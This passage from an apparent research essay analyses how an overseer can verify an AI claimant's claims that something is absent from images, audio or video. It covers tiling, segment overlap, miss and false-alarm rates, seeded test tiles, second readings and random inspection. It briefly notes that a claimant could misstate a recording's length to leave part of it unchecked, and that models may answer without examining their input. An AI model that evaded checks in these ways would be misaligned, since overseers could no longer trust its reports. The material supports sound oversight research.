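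At a target scale of 1.5, a square picture for Claude can span at most 46 times the target's width, which is 920 original pixels for a 20-pixel car and 2,944 for a 64-pixel van. Scanning the photograph with several tile sizes can therefore reveal relations between large objects that are far apart, but no single picture can show two 20-pixel cars 3,000 pixels apart in enough detail.

The judge can get around part of this limit by looking at the tile together with a lower-resolution picture of a wider area. Juybari, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Context-guided segmentation for histopathologic cancer segmentation*, built a model that does this for lymph-node slides. They compared four versions of it with models that received only the detailed view. In every pair, the model with context had a Dice score 0.03 to 0.04 higher. This score measures how well the area marked as cancer matches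 the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The improvement is modest. For the best pair, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.70, and each figure had a standard deviation of more than 0.1. The models with context were also about twice as large, but size alone probably does not explain the improvement, because the larger detail-only models did worse than the smaller ones of the same type.

In the car park, the overview could serve as the wider picture. It would show the leaking pipe's dark strip and might show a gap in one row of lamp posts. It would not help with a pattern that exists only in the fine texture, because shrinking a photograph removes fine detail. When Evans and colleagues removed the fine detail from mammograms in one experiment, *d*′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26.

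An overview verdict brings back some of the original problem, because it is a single judgement about the whole photograph. The checker can look at the overview and give a second opinion, but if the two opinions differ on a general impression, the overseer can't settle the disagreement by sending someone to look at a particular place.

A model can also use context that the checker can't see. *TICON* (2025) takes a numerical description of each tile in a tissue slide and adjusts it using the other tiles. This improved results for individual tiles and whole slides. But a verdict based on the adjusted description depends on the rest of the slide, so a checker who sees only the tile may disagree with a correct verdict.

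### Splitting the claim

For some claims, the overseer can ask for facts about each tile and use them to work out the relation. To test whether any two vans have the same number, the overseer asks the claimant to list every van in each tile with its position and number. The overseer can then compare the lists without seeing the photograph.

The overseer then has to trust that the lists are complete and the numbers are right. Checking the lists is harder than checking "there is no vehicle", where finding one car out of ten is enough to refute the claim. If the claimant misses either copy of van 17, or reads one of them as 11, the lists won't show the duplicate. The claim that no two vans match therefore depends on another claim of absence for every tile, that the tile contains no van missing from its list.

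Totals have a similar weakness. A program can add up the vehicles in all the tiles and use their positions to remove duplicates. But if the claimant misses 5% of the 315 vehicles, the total is about 299 and the car park appears to be within its limit.

For the ambulance bays, the claimant can report the position of every vehicle and every reserved bay, and a program can check whether any vehicle is in a reserved bay. The overseer must then trust that the claimant has found all the reserved bays. A site plan from the car park's owner would be a better source of the bays' positions, because it doesn't depend on the claimant.

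Some comparisons are hard to put into words, so the judge has to see two tiles together. If any tile might need comparing with any other, the 63 tiles form 63 × 62/2 = 1,953 pairs. Comparing the left side with the right takes only 28 pairs in the evenly spaced grid, because each of the seven rows has four mirrored pairs and an unpaired middle tile. The overseer must then trust that the two sides should match.

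Splitting the claim works only if someone can say which facts matter. Radiologists can't yet do this for their first impressions of mammograms. Evans and colleagues tested whether the radiologists were responding to breast density, but density ratings had almost no correlation with ratings of abnormality. Raat and colleagues report that the exact features behind these impressions are still unknown. The overseer could collect a suspicion score for each tile and add the scores up, but would not know whether the scores measured anything relevant until someone tested them on images with known answers.

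## Splitting recordings into time segments

The protocol also works for recordings, with time segments in place of tiles. Suppose a microphone in the car park records for an hour, and the claimant, now a model that processes audio, reports that the recording contains no car horn.

### Segment length and overlap

Say each honk lasts at most 2 seconds and each segment lasts 10. Without overlap, the hour makes 360 segments with 359 borders between them. A 2-second honk can start at any point in the first 3,598 seconds, and a border cuts it if it starts less than 2 seconds before that border. The chance of a cut is:

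359 × 2/3,598 = 0.20, or 20%

If neighbouring segments share 2 seconds, every honk falls entirely within at least one segment, for the same reason as in images. A new segment then starts every 8 seconds, and the hour needs (3,600 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 449.75 segments, rounded up to 450. The last one would run 2 seconds past the end, so the program starts it 2 seconds earlier.

Overlap costs more when segments are short:

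| Segment length | Segments without overlap | 2-second events cut | Segments with a 2-second overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1,200 | 67% | 3,598 |
| 5 seconds | 720 | 40% | 1,200 |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 20% | 450 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 7% | 129 |
| 60 seconds | 60 | 3% | 63 |

BirdNET, a widely used program that recognises birds by their calls, analyses recordings in 3-second segments, which don't overlap by default. *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two experts on 930 one-minute recordings from a Munich rooftop. With no overlap and a low confidence threshold of 0.1, BirdNET found 69% of the species the experts had identified in each minute but made 2,267 false reports. A 2-second overlap and a threshold of 0.54 gave the best balance of misses and false reports, cutting false reports to 426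 but finding only 56% of the species. An overseer checking a claim of absence would therefore do better with the first setting, because it missed fewer species.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, because the threshold changed too. Averaged over the other settings, the F1 score was 0.55 with no overlap or 1 second of overlap, and 0.45 with 2.9 seconds. More segments also give the program more chances to make a false report.

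Fairbairn and colleagues recommend an overlap of 1 to 2 seconds for short recordings and none for long ones, because a bird whose call was cut off at a segment boundary will probably call again. Over all 930 minutes, BirdNET without overlap detected all 23 species the experts found, though it also reported 70 others. The overseer can't rely on repetition for a car horn, which may sound only once.

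The experts also missed a species, the song thrush. BirdNET reported it 14 times, and an expert who listened again confirmed all 14 reports. The researchers did not count correct reports of absence, because BirdNET and the experts could both have missed a species.

In *RealDESED*, Schmid, Primus and colleagues (2026) tested a household sound detector that uses 10-second segments. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards correct timing as well as recognition, was 0.711 without overlap. The score rose to 0.731 when a new segment started every 5 seconds and to 0.736 when one started every 2.5 seconds, so most of the gain came from the first halving of the interval. The detector scored 0.97 on vacuum cleaners and 0.44 on light switches, although some of that difference may reflect timing errors on very short clicks.

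Schmid and colleagues also got better scores by averaging the results of overlapping segments than by taking the highest result. But as with boxes in images, averaging can push a honk's score below the threshold if only one segment captures it clearly.

### Quiet and masked sounds

A honk can be too quiet to detect, but it can't fall between two measurements, because a typical recorder measures the sound 48,000 times a second. In open air, a sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a horn 160 metres from the microphone is about 24 decibels quieter than one at 10 metres. Shorter segments don't make the horn louder, and turning up the volume raises the background noise by the same amount.

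A louder sound of similar pitch can also mask a honk. If a lorry idles beside the microphone for five minutes, the right verdict about distant horns in those segments is "cannot tell".

The overseer should therefore state the faintest target as well as the longest, for example "any horn sounded inside the car park". Someone can then sound a horn at the far corner to find out whether the claimant recognises it. *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance* (2026) similarly tests 20 bird species, comparing BirdNET's confidence at various distances with its confidence at 1 foot. The overseer can also use a program to measure the noise level in every segment and find where a horn that faint would be inaudible.

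Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpotSound*, asked audio models whether a named sound occurred in a clip. The important figure for a claim of absence is the share of present sounds that a model recognised. Audio Flamingo 3 recognised 89% in a set of 10-second clips but only 66% in a set of 60-second clips, while Qwen2-Audio recognised 58% in the short clips and 72% in the long ones. The two sets also contain different kinds of sound, so these results don't show whether shorter segments help. When Sun and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 on pairs of present and absent sounds, it recognised 93% in the short clips and 85% in the long ones, so it would still have wrongly reported 7% of the present sounds in the short clips as absent.

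Another model in the study, TimeAudio, gave start and end times even for sounds that weren't there. *Investigating Query-Insensitive Behavior in Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding* (Kołodziejczyk, Presta et al., 2026) found similar behaviour in models that locate events in video, which still returned plausible times and places when the description was unrelated to the video or missing. A model that always returns a location can't serve as a claimant, because it never outputs "absent".

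### Events that fall between frames

Most video models receive only a sample of the frames, so a brief event may be missing from the input, just as a small target may be lost when a photograph is shrunk. If a model receives *f* frames per second, an event lasting *d* seconds appears in at least one of them with probability *d* × *f*, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a program samples one frame a second from an hour of security video of a car park, and the target is a torch flash lasting 0.3 seconds. A frame will catch the flash 30% of the time. Otherwise, a checker who looks at the same frames will agree with the claimant that there was no flash, and only someone who goes back to the original video can find it. To catch every such flash, the program must sample frames no more than 0.3 seconds apart. Four frames a second is enough, but that produces 14,400 frames instead of 3,600.

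Tests on long videos often use few frames. The videos in *VideoOdyssey* (2026) average 109 minutes, so 64 frames means one about every 102 seconds, and 256 frames means one about every 26 seconds. A 0.3-second flash would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing in the 64-frame sample and a 1.2% chance of appearing in the 256-frame sample. The benchmark takes frames at fixed intervals, so asking the model again gives it the same frames.

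*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with 1,000 questions about brief events. In a sample of 300 videos, half the events lasted 0.54 seconds or less. Reviewers judged that the frames the models received showed enough of the event in 42% to 44% of cases at one frame a second, and in 90% to 97% at eight frames a second. The simple formula is optimistic because a frame can fall within an event without showing it clearly.

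More frames didn't solve the problem completely. Four open models answered only 21% to 32% of the questions correctly even when reviewers judged the frames sufficient. People who watched the videos answered 84% of a sample of the questions correctly. The models' average accuracy fell from 22% on videos of 10 to 20 seconds to 4% on videos longer than three minutes. Only 21 videos were that long, and frame limits meant that many models received them in less detail, but the result favours sending one short segment at a time.

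Choosing frames that seem relevant to the question is no safer than spacing them evenly. In one comparison, 64 evenly spaced frames caught 582 of 609 events, while two methods that select frames by relevance caught at most 567.

A claimant can also pass a demanding test that avoids these problems. *AVOC* (2026) hides a spoken six-digit number in more than an hour of audio, or shows one in the video, and asks the model to find it. The spoken number has the same average loudness as the surrounding recording, and the frame sampling never misses the on-screen number, so a model that finds every number could still miss a distant horn or a torch flash.

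### Questions about events that never happened

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) includes questions that presuppose an event that isn't in the video. Three open models accepted the false event as real in 19% to 38% of cases, and none refused to answer. When the instructions explicitly allowed refusal, the models refused at most 26% of these questions. In *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), all ten audio models tested gave hallucinated answers to more than half of the questions about the context of non-speech sounds, apparently because they accepted what the questions suggested.

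These errors mostly produce false alarms, but a model's "absent" is also unreliable if it answers without checking the recording. The overseer can test for this by including some blank segments, for which the right verdict is "cannot tell". In the same study of presupposed events, Qwen3-VL-8B refused only 2.5% of questions about blank videos, while a version that reasons before answering refused 89%. The overseer can also ask both whether an event is present and whether it is absent, as *NOAH* (2025) does. If the claimant answers "yes" to both, the checker should examine that segment.

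### Long events and slow changes

Sounds have no natural maximum length. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) gives a range of lengths from about a tenth of a second to continuous, as in the hum of a power line. A burglar alarm that rings for 30 seconds does not fit in a 10-second segment. As with the cable across the car park, the overseer can redefine the target as a piece that fits, such as "any 2 seconds of a ringing alarm".

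Some sounds can't be recognised from a short segment. A smoke detector with a low battery may chirp once a minute. The regular repetition identifies it, but a 10-second segment contains at most one chirp, which a judge could take for a bird. A hum that lasts the whole hour sounds the same in every segment, so the judge may take it for normal background. A recording of the car park on a quiet night would give the judge something to compare it with.

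A slow change may be inaudible in every segment. If a failing fan gets 6 decibels louder over the hour, it gets less than 0.02 decibels louder within each segment. The overseer needs an overview, such as a graph of the sound level over the hour, which a program can draw without anyone listening. For video, a time-lapse with one frame a minute could show a puddle spreading across the tarmac, but it would be useless for finding a torch flash.

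Other claims depend on a state that persists between events. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested whether video models could track simple events. When the researchers gave models only the frames around each bounce of a ball, the share of exactly correct counts rose from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%. According to the paper, the same method is unsuitable for tracking changes of state, because it removes the frames that show the system's state between changes.

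### Claims about order

The claim "the alarm never sounded after the door opened" is not local. It is true of a recording in which the alarm sounds at minute 10 and the door opens at minute 40, and of another in which the alarm sounds at minute 2 and the door opens at minute 5. But it is false of a mosaic that combines the door opening at minute 5 from the second recording with the alarm at minute 10 from the first.

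Liu and colleagues found a similar difference when they shuffled the frames of their videos. Three models were no less accurate at judging whether a brief event had occurred, but all three became less accurate at counting events, with one dropping from 21% to 11%.

The overseer can split the claim by asking when the door first opened. If the answer is minute 20, the original claim becomes two claims of absence: the door did not open before minute 20, and the alarm did not sound after it. The claimant needs to search the earlier segments only for the door and the later ones only for the alarm. If the door had also opened at minute 12 and the alarm had sounded at minute 15, missing the earlier opening would make the false claim appear true.

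The checker first has to settle the wording of the claim, because an alarm that was already ringing when the door opened may or may not count. Timing errors also matter when the events are close together. *Event-Grounded Question Answering over Long Audio via Structured Retrieval* (2026) reports that audio models are considerably better at detecting events than at timing them. If the claimant places the door and the alarm half a second apart, the checker should listen to a segment that contains both.

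### What the timestamps can prove

An overseer who can't hear the recording can still check from the start and end times alone that the segments cover all of it:

- The first segment starts at zero.
- Each later segment starts at least 2 seconds before the previous one ends.
- The last segment ends where the file ends.

The length of the recording has to come from the file or whoever made the recording. Otherwise, a claimant could say that a 60-minute recording is 55 minutes long, supply 413 segments with no gaps between them, and leave out the last five minutes.

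Checking every segment of a file may not cover the whole hour, because the recorder may have stopped and started. The Munich recorder ran for only one minute in every ten, so a bird could have sung unrecorded in the other nine. Some devices pass on only the recordings in which a small detector finds something. *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* (2026) describes a detector designed to miss at most 2% of segments that contain birds, and notes that missed calls can't be recovered later. The overseer should therefore compare the length of the file with the clock times when recording began and ended.

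For video, the overseer also needs the time of every frame. A segment labelled "0 to 10 seconds" may contain only ten frames, so most of the torch flashes could fall between frames even if the segments cover the whole hour. A program should confirm that no two neighbouring frames are further apart than the shortest event lasts.

Timestamps also don't show how much of a segment the model received. According to *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026), one Qwen model can take in only about 21.8 minutes of audio, and the usual single call silently cuts off the rest. A claimant built on that model would receive little more than a third of the hour-long recording if it were sent in one piece. Ten-second segments avoid this limit. To detect other losses, a program could add a spoken random number after each segment and require the claimant to repeat it, much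 like the code printed beside a tile.

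## From tile verdicts to a verdict on the whole

Suppose the scan of the car park photograph meets every premise except reliability, and all 63 verdicts are "absent". How sure the overseer can be then depends on the judge's error rates. The *miss rate*, *q*, is the probability that the judge calls a tile empty when it contains a target. The *false alarm rate*, *f*, is the probability that the judge reports a target in an empty tile.

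### Misses and false alarms

Across 63 verdicts, each 99% reliable, the risk of a false alarm accumulates, but the risk of a miss does not. If the photograph contains one car, lying in one tile, the scan misses it only if the judge gets that tile wrong. The chance of that is *q*, whether the grid has ten tiles or a thousand. Cutting smaller tiles can change *q*, because it changes how large the car appears and how much surrounds it, but the verdicts on the other 62 tiles have no effect. With three cars, the scan reports nothing only if it misses all three, which has probability *q*³ if the errors are independent.

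False alarms do accumulate, because every empty tile is another opportunity for one. At 1% a tile, the chance of at least one in an empty photograph is:

1 − 0.99⁶³ = 0.47, or 47%

To bring that down to 5%, the judge would need a false alarm rate of 0.08% per tile. The judge could get closer by requiring stronger evidence before reporting anything, but it would then miss more targets. Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off by running the detector OWLv2 on photographs of objects and on copies with one part erased. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, OWLv2 found the part in 47% of the unedited photographs and reported it in 16% of the edited ones. At a threshold low enough to find the part in 80% of the unedited photographs, OWLv2 reported it in about 59% of the edited ones. In one case it mistook the hole of a drinking fountain's bubbler for a drain hole.

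For a claim of absence, the overseer should accept the false alarms and have the checker look at every tile where the claimant reports a vehicle. A false-alarm rate of 1% per tile leads to fewer than one unnecessary check per photograph on average. But the checker can also reject a true report, which adds to the misses. If the claimant misses 10% of vehicles and the checker rejects 5% of true reports, together they miss 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5% of vehicles.

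### How far to believe an all-clear

The result is an all-clear if every tile ends up marked "absent". The probability that an all-clear is true depends on the miss rate and on how many vehicles the overseer expected before the scan.

Let the number of vehicles in a photograph follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the usual model for events that occur independently of one another. The probability of exactly *k* vehicles is then e^(−λ) λ^*k*/*k*!, and the probability of none is e^(−λ). The scan misses all *k* with probability *q*^*k*. Adding up every possible *k*, the probability that the scan finds no vehicle is:

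Σ e^(−λ) (λ*q*)^*k*/*k*! = e^(−λ) · e^(λ*q*) = e^(−λ(1−*q*))

Dividing the probability that there is no vehicle by the probability that the scan finds none gives the probability that an all-clear is true:

e^(−λ) / e^(−λ(1−*q*)) = e^(−λ*q*)

False alarms make all-clears rarer but no less trustworthy, because they prevent about the same share of all-clears whether or not the photograph contains a vehicle.

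Suppose earlier flights found an average of one vehicle in every two photographs, so λ is 0.5. Before the scan, the overseer can be 61% confident that the photograph contains no vehicle. After an all-clear from a judge who misses 10% of vehicles, that confidence rises to e^(−0.05), or 95%.

| Expected vehicles (λ) | Before the scan | All-clear, *q* = 10% | All-clear, *q* = 30% | All-clear, *q* = 50% |
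|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 95% | 86% | 78% |
| 2 | 14% | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 5 | 1% | 61% | 22% | 8% |

In a busy car park, even a good judge's all-clear leaves a lot of doubt. The overseer has to get λ from somewhere other than the claimant, such as past counts.

The product λ*q* is the number of vehicles the scan is expected to miss, so the overseer can calculate it for each kind of vehicle and add the results. If λ is 0.4 and the miss rate is 2% for large vehicles, and λ is 0.1 and the miss rate is 42% for small ones, the sum is 0.008 + 0.042 = 0.05. Confidence is again 95%, but most of the remaining doubt is about small vehicles, and a closer look at the large ones would hardly reduce it.

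The formula assumes that a judge who misses one vehicle is no more likely to miss the next. Fog breaks this assumption. Suppose the judge misses nothing in nine photographs out of ten and everything in the tenth, which is foggy. The average miss rate is still 10%, but with λ = 2 an all-clear is true only 61% of the time instead of 82%. If the judge answered "cannot tell" for the foggy photograph, there would be no false all-clear.

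### Counting "cannot tell"

A tile with the verdict "cannot tell" should count as a tile that nobody has searched. If trees hide the ground in six of the 63 tiles, and vehicles are equally likely to be anywhere, 9.5% of the expected vehicles are in those six tiles and the scan misses all of them. It misses 10% of the rest. With λ = 0.5:

e^(−0.5 × (0.095 + 0.905 × 0.10)) = 0.91

Counting the six tiles as "absent" would have given 95% confidence. If drivers like to park in the shade and, say, half of the expected vehicles are under the trees, confidence falls to 76%.

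Sometimes even this is too generous, because a "cannot tell" answer can itself be a sign of a target. Suppose the claimant gives it for 30% of tiles that contain a small car but only 5% of empty ones. Each "cannot tell" then raises the chance that the tile contains a car about sixfold, from 0.8% to nearly 5%. The checker should look at those tiles first.

The verdict on the whole photograph is "present" if any tile has a confirmed vehicle, and "absent" only if all 63 tiles are "absent". If no vehicle is confirmed but some tiles remain undecided, the verdict is "cannot tell", though the overseer can still accept the narrower claim that no vehicle is visible in the other tiles.

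### Absence as a lack of evidence

A model that scored each patch of an image might let the overseer automatically separate "looked and found nothing" from "could not tell". *PROVE* is a useful test of this idea because it infers absence from weak evidence. It divides an image into 196 patches and gives each one a number α, which grows with evidence that the patch belongs to the object in question, and a number β, which grows with evidence that it doesn't. Both start at 1, so a patch with no evidence either way has a total of 2. The program reports the object as absent if the highest total of any patch is low.

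So strong evidence *against* a car in one patch counts towards a car being present in the image. Bare tarmac next to a car might have α = 1 and β = 15. The total of 16 is high, so the image counts as containing a car. In an image without a car, training pushes every patch back towards α = β = 1, even tarmac that looks exactly the same. *PROVE* justifies this design on the grounds that if patches in empty images also had a high β, they would be indistinguishable from the background around a real object.

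The score therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases. A total of 2 means the model has no evidence about a patch, but training also uses that total to represent absence. A photograph too dark to show anything would probably get low totals and the verdict "absent", although the paper doesn't test this. Small targets have the same problem. The model shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a 20-pixel car in a 1,024-pixel tile would be about four pixels wide. If the car didn't affect the patch scores, the verdict would again be "absent".

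On two test sets, the program wrongly reported 7% and 13% of present objects as absent, and correctly reported about two-thirds of absent objects as absent. Those miss rates are respectable, but the test sets were ordinary photographs in which most objects were much easier to see than a distant car.

Using α and β separately could in principle distinguish all three verdicts: a high α somewhere would mean "present", a high β everywhere would mean "absent", and low values of both would mean "cannot tell". The researchers tried a score based on α alone, which caught about as many absent objects but wrongly rejected more present ones. Training had still pushed the model's output for empty images towards no evidence, so a fair test would need a model that learns to give empty tarmac a high β.

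People face the same problem. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* points out that nothing in an empty display draws attention to the target's absence. A searcher who answers "absent" relies on the thought "I would have found it". For an overseer, that thought amounts to a claim about the miss rate, and the evidence on human searchers suggests treating it with caution.

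### Nodules in view but missed

Tiling makes a judge cover the whole image, but a judge can look at a target and still miss it. Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules*, measured both failures to look at a target and failures to recognize it. They added 157 artificial nodules, each 5 millimetres wide, at random places in 40 lung CT scans. Thirteen radiologists searched the scans while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers counted part of the lung as searched if it lay within 50 pixels, about 3 centimetres, of a point the radiologist had looked at.

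According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, readers searched only 27% of the lung on average, and 990 of the 992 nodules they detected lay within the searched part. But they also missed many nodules there. The least successful reader recognised 47 of the 100 nodules within their searched area, and the most successful recognised 103 of 124. If tiles had brought every nodule into view and recognition rates had stayed the same, these two readers would still have missed 53% and 17% of the nodules. Some of these misses may still have been failures to look, because an area counted as searched if it was within 3 centimetres of the reader's gaze, even if the reader never looked at it directly.

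Earlier work on chest films supports this. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that Kundel and Nodine divided missed nodules into three groups. Readers had never looked near about 30% of them, had looked briefly at 25%, and had looked at 45% for more than 0.6 seconds. The longer looks suggest that readers had noticed those nodules and dismissed them. If tiling made readers look everywhere and changed nothing else, it would prevent about 30% of misses, reducing a miss rate of 30% to 21%.

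### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which matters for any human checker who works through dozens of empty tiles. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the effect in 2005. People are also quicker to answer "absent" when targets are rare, as Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*. Changing only how often targets appear can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. With λ = 0.5, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 35% would reduce confidence in an all-clear from 95% to 84%.

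Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded an average of 1.8 standard deviations more evidence before answering "present". Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not change reliably. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

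The effect seen in students looking for letters on a screen also appears in radiologists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in that session. Laboratory studies with radiologists have given more mixed results.

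*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies that resemble tiling, which one would hope forces a more thorough search. Showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at didn't reduce the effect, and neither did showing a display in two halves, one after the other. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target did remove the effect, but it produced a false alarm on every display without a target. When another team added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. A checker who reviews doubtful patches picked out by the claimant is doing much the same as that second step.

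It is less clear whether AI models have this problem. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A model that receives one tile per call has no memory of earlier empty tiles, so it can't get bored or learn from them that vehicles are rare. A model could still learn this from its instructions, or from judging many tiles in one long conversation.

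### What models expect to see

Models' own expectations can produce either kind of error, depending on the claim. The models that Guo and colleagues tested rarely overlooked a part that was there, but often reported one that the researchers had erased. If the overseer wants to know whether an aeroplane has an engine, such reports are false alarms.

But an overseer can't use the miss rate for one claim to check the opposite claim. If the claim is "no part is missing from this aeroplane", the target is the gap, and a model that reports an engine where there is none has missed it. The miss rate across the ten models is 25% to 56%. With 0.5 missing parts expected, an all-clear would be true 88% of the time with the best model and 76% with the worst.

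An older model, LLaVA-1.5, also had the bias towards "yes". It correctly answered 95% of the questions in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) when the answer was "yes" and 48% when it was "no". More reasoning doesn't seem to remove the bias. GPT-5.2 recognised 65% of the missing parts with reasoning switched off and 58% at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance.

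For vehicles on tarmac, this bias would mostly cause false alarms, but probably only a few, because bare tarmac doesn't suggest a car as strongly as a wing suggests an engine.

### Second readings

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of vehicles, and the overseer counts a tile as empty only if both call it empty. If their errors are independent, they both miss a given vehicle only 1% of the time. Usually they are not independent, because a grey car in deep shadow is hard for everyone. With a correlation of ρ between their misses, the chance that both miss is:

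*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss the vehicle | Confidence in an all-clear, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 97.3% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 95.1% |

The judges' misses can be highly correlated even when the judges never communicate. If 8% of vehicles are so well hidden that both judges always miss them, and each judge misses about 2% of the rest at random, then each judge misses about 10% of all vehicles. The two together miss about 8%, so the second reading removes only about a fifth of the misses, and a third or fourth would remove almost none of those that remain.

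Experiments in which two people do the same search have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes one of Wolfe's attempts to improve searches for rare targets, in which pairs of people did not detect more of them. Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second reader did help.

The results from Guo and colleagues are a reason for caution about asking several AI models. All ten models tended to make the same kind of mistake, although the paper doesn't report whether they made it on the same photographs. Asking one model twice is likely to help even less. It also isn't safe to give a model another judge's verdict and let it decide. The researchers gave each model a simulated detector result that always correctly indicated that the erased part was absent. When they added it after the model's first answer, Qwen 3.5 Plus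 improved from 48% to 74%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 70% to 67%. A program that counts the separate verdicts would have included the correct result every time.

The overseer can avoid guessing ρ by having both judges examine the same tiles with known targets and using the share that both miss in place of *q*.

### Measuring the miss rate

An overseer can measure *q* with *seeded tiles*, in which a program has placed a known target. For the car park, the program copies some real tiles, pastes a vehicle into each copy and mixes the copies with the originals. The claimant has to judge both versions, because a verdict on a seeded copy doesn't show whether the original was empty.

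A claimant that finds the vehicle in all 60 seeded tiles could still have a miss rate above zero. If the miss rate is *q*, the probability of no misses in 60 tiles is (1 − *q*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is 4.9%. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. One miss in 60 raises the bound to 7.7%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the claimant would need to find the vehicle in 299 tiles without a miss. These bounds hold only for vehicles like the seeded ones, so a test with 60 white vans doesn't show how often the claimant misses small grey cars. "Cannot tell" verdicts on seeded tiles should be counted separately, because they are neither finds nor false "absent" verdicts.

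Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, a system that adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags and immediately notifies screeners when they spot one. According to Becker and colleagues, an operator whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training.

With human checkers, seeding can change the miss rate it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students look for rare letters and added displays that always contained a target. In one experiment, the share of real targets the students found rose from 68% to 76%. In another, they looked for a T or an O, and when every added target was a T, they became no better at finding an O. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at items resembling the target they had seen most often, rather than looking at more items. A checker who keeps finding seeded vans may therefore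 get better at finding vans but not motorcycles.

Too many seeds also make targets common, which hides the rare-target effect. If a human checker sees 60 seeded tiles among 63 real ones, nearly half the tiles contain a vehicle. To keep that share at 5%, the overseer would need to spread the 60 seeds over about 18 photographs. The overseer should also avoid confirming every correct "absent", because Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "absent" when people learned after each display whether they were right.

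### When artificial targets mislead

Models can respond differently to an edited picture than to a real one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, studied this with nine models that judge other models' answers. They gave each judge a picture and a line of reasoning with one false statement about the picture, such as the wrong height for a bar in a chart. Then they edited the picture to make the statement true and recorded whether the verdict changed. Separately, they tested whether each judge, given the original picture, scored correct reasoning above the version with the false statement.

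By their estimate, a typical judge on the two larger data sets responded to only about half the edits to details that it could otherwise read. The most extreme result came from a set of only 22 pictures, where Llama-3.2-Vision spotted every false statement about the original pictures but never changed its verdict after an edit. On its own, the failure to respond to edits would have suggested that the model ignored the pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine, did better on both tests.

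A seeded tile is also an edited picture, so a claimant that misses pasted cars may be better at finding real ones. The measured miss rate would then be too high, which is the safer direction for an error. The reason the judges missed so many edits is unclear. Three of the four judges were no more likely to notice when Khanbayov and Kurban changed the bars in charts by larger amounts, so faintness alone does not seem to explain the misses.

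The opposite error is more dangerous. A pasted car may be easier to find than a real one because it has a hard outline or a shadow that falls the wrong way. The overseer can test for this by pasting patches of bare tarmac into other tiles with the same program. If the claimant reports vehicles there, it is reacting to the pasting. Khanbayov and Kurban used a similar control, and it changed their scores very little.

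Where possible, the overseer should also use tiles with real vehicles from earlier photographs of the same car park. Someone other than the claimant must have found those vehicles, because a collection of only those the claimant spotted would leave out the kind that the claimant tends to miss.

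## How many tiles must be inspected at random

Suppose the claimant has judged all 63 tiles of the car park photograph "absent", and the overseer can have only some of them checked. A program draws tiles at random, and the checker examines each one without seeing the claimant's verdict. An "absent" verdict is false if the tile contains a vehicle.

### The chance of catching a false verdict

Let *N* be the number of tiles, *d* the number of false verdicts and *n* the number of inspections, and write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The program could draw C(*N*, *n*) different samples, all equally likely. A sample misses every false verdict only if all its tiles come from the *N* − *d* tiles with true verdicts, and there are C(*N* − *d*, *n*) such samples. The chance that the sample includes at least one false verdict is therefore:

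1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*)

With one false verdict, this is simply *n*/*N*. Ten inspections catch it 10/63 = 16% of the time, and a 95% chance takes 0.95 × 63 = 59.85 inspections, rounded up to 60. The overseer would have to check nearly the whole photograph. More false verdicts are easier to catch:

| False verdicts among 63 | Chance that 10 inspections catch one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
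|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 60 |
| 2 | 29% | 49 |
| 3 | 41% | 40 |
| 6 | 66% | 24 |
| 10 | 85% | 16 |

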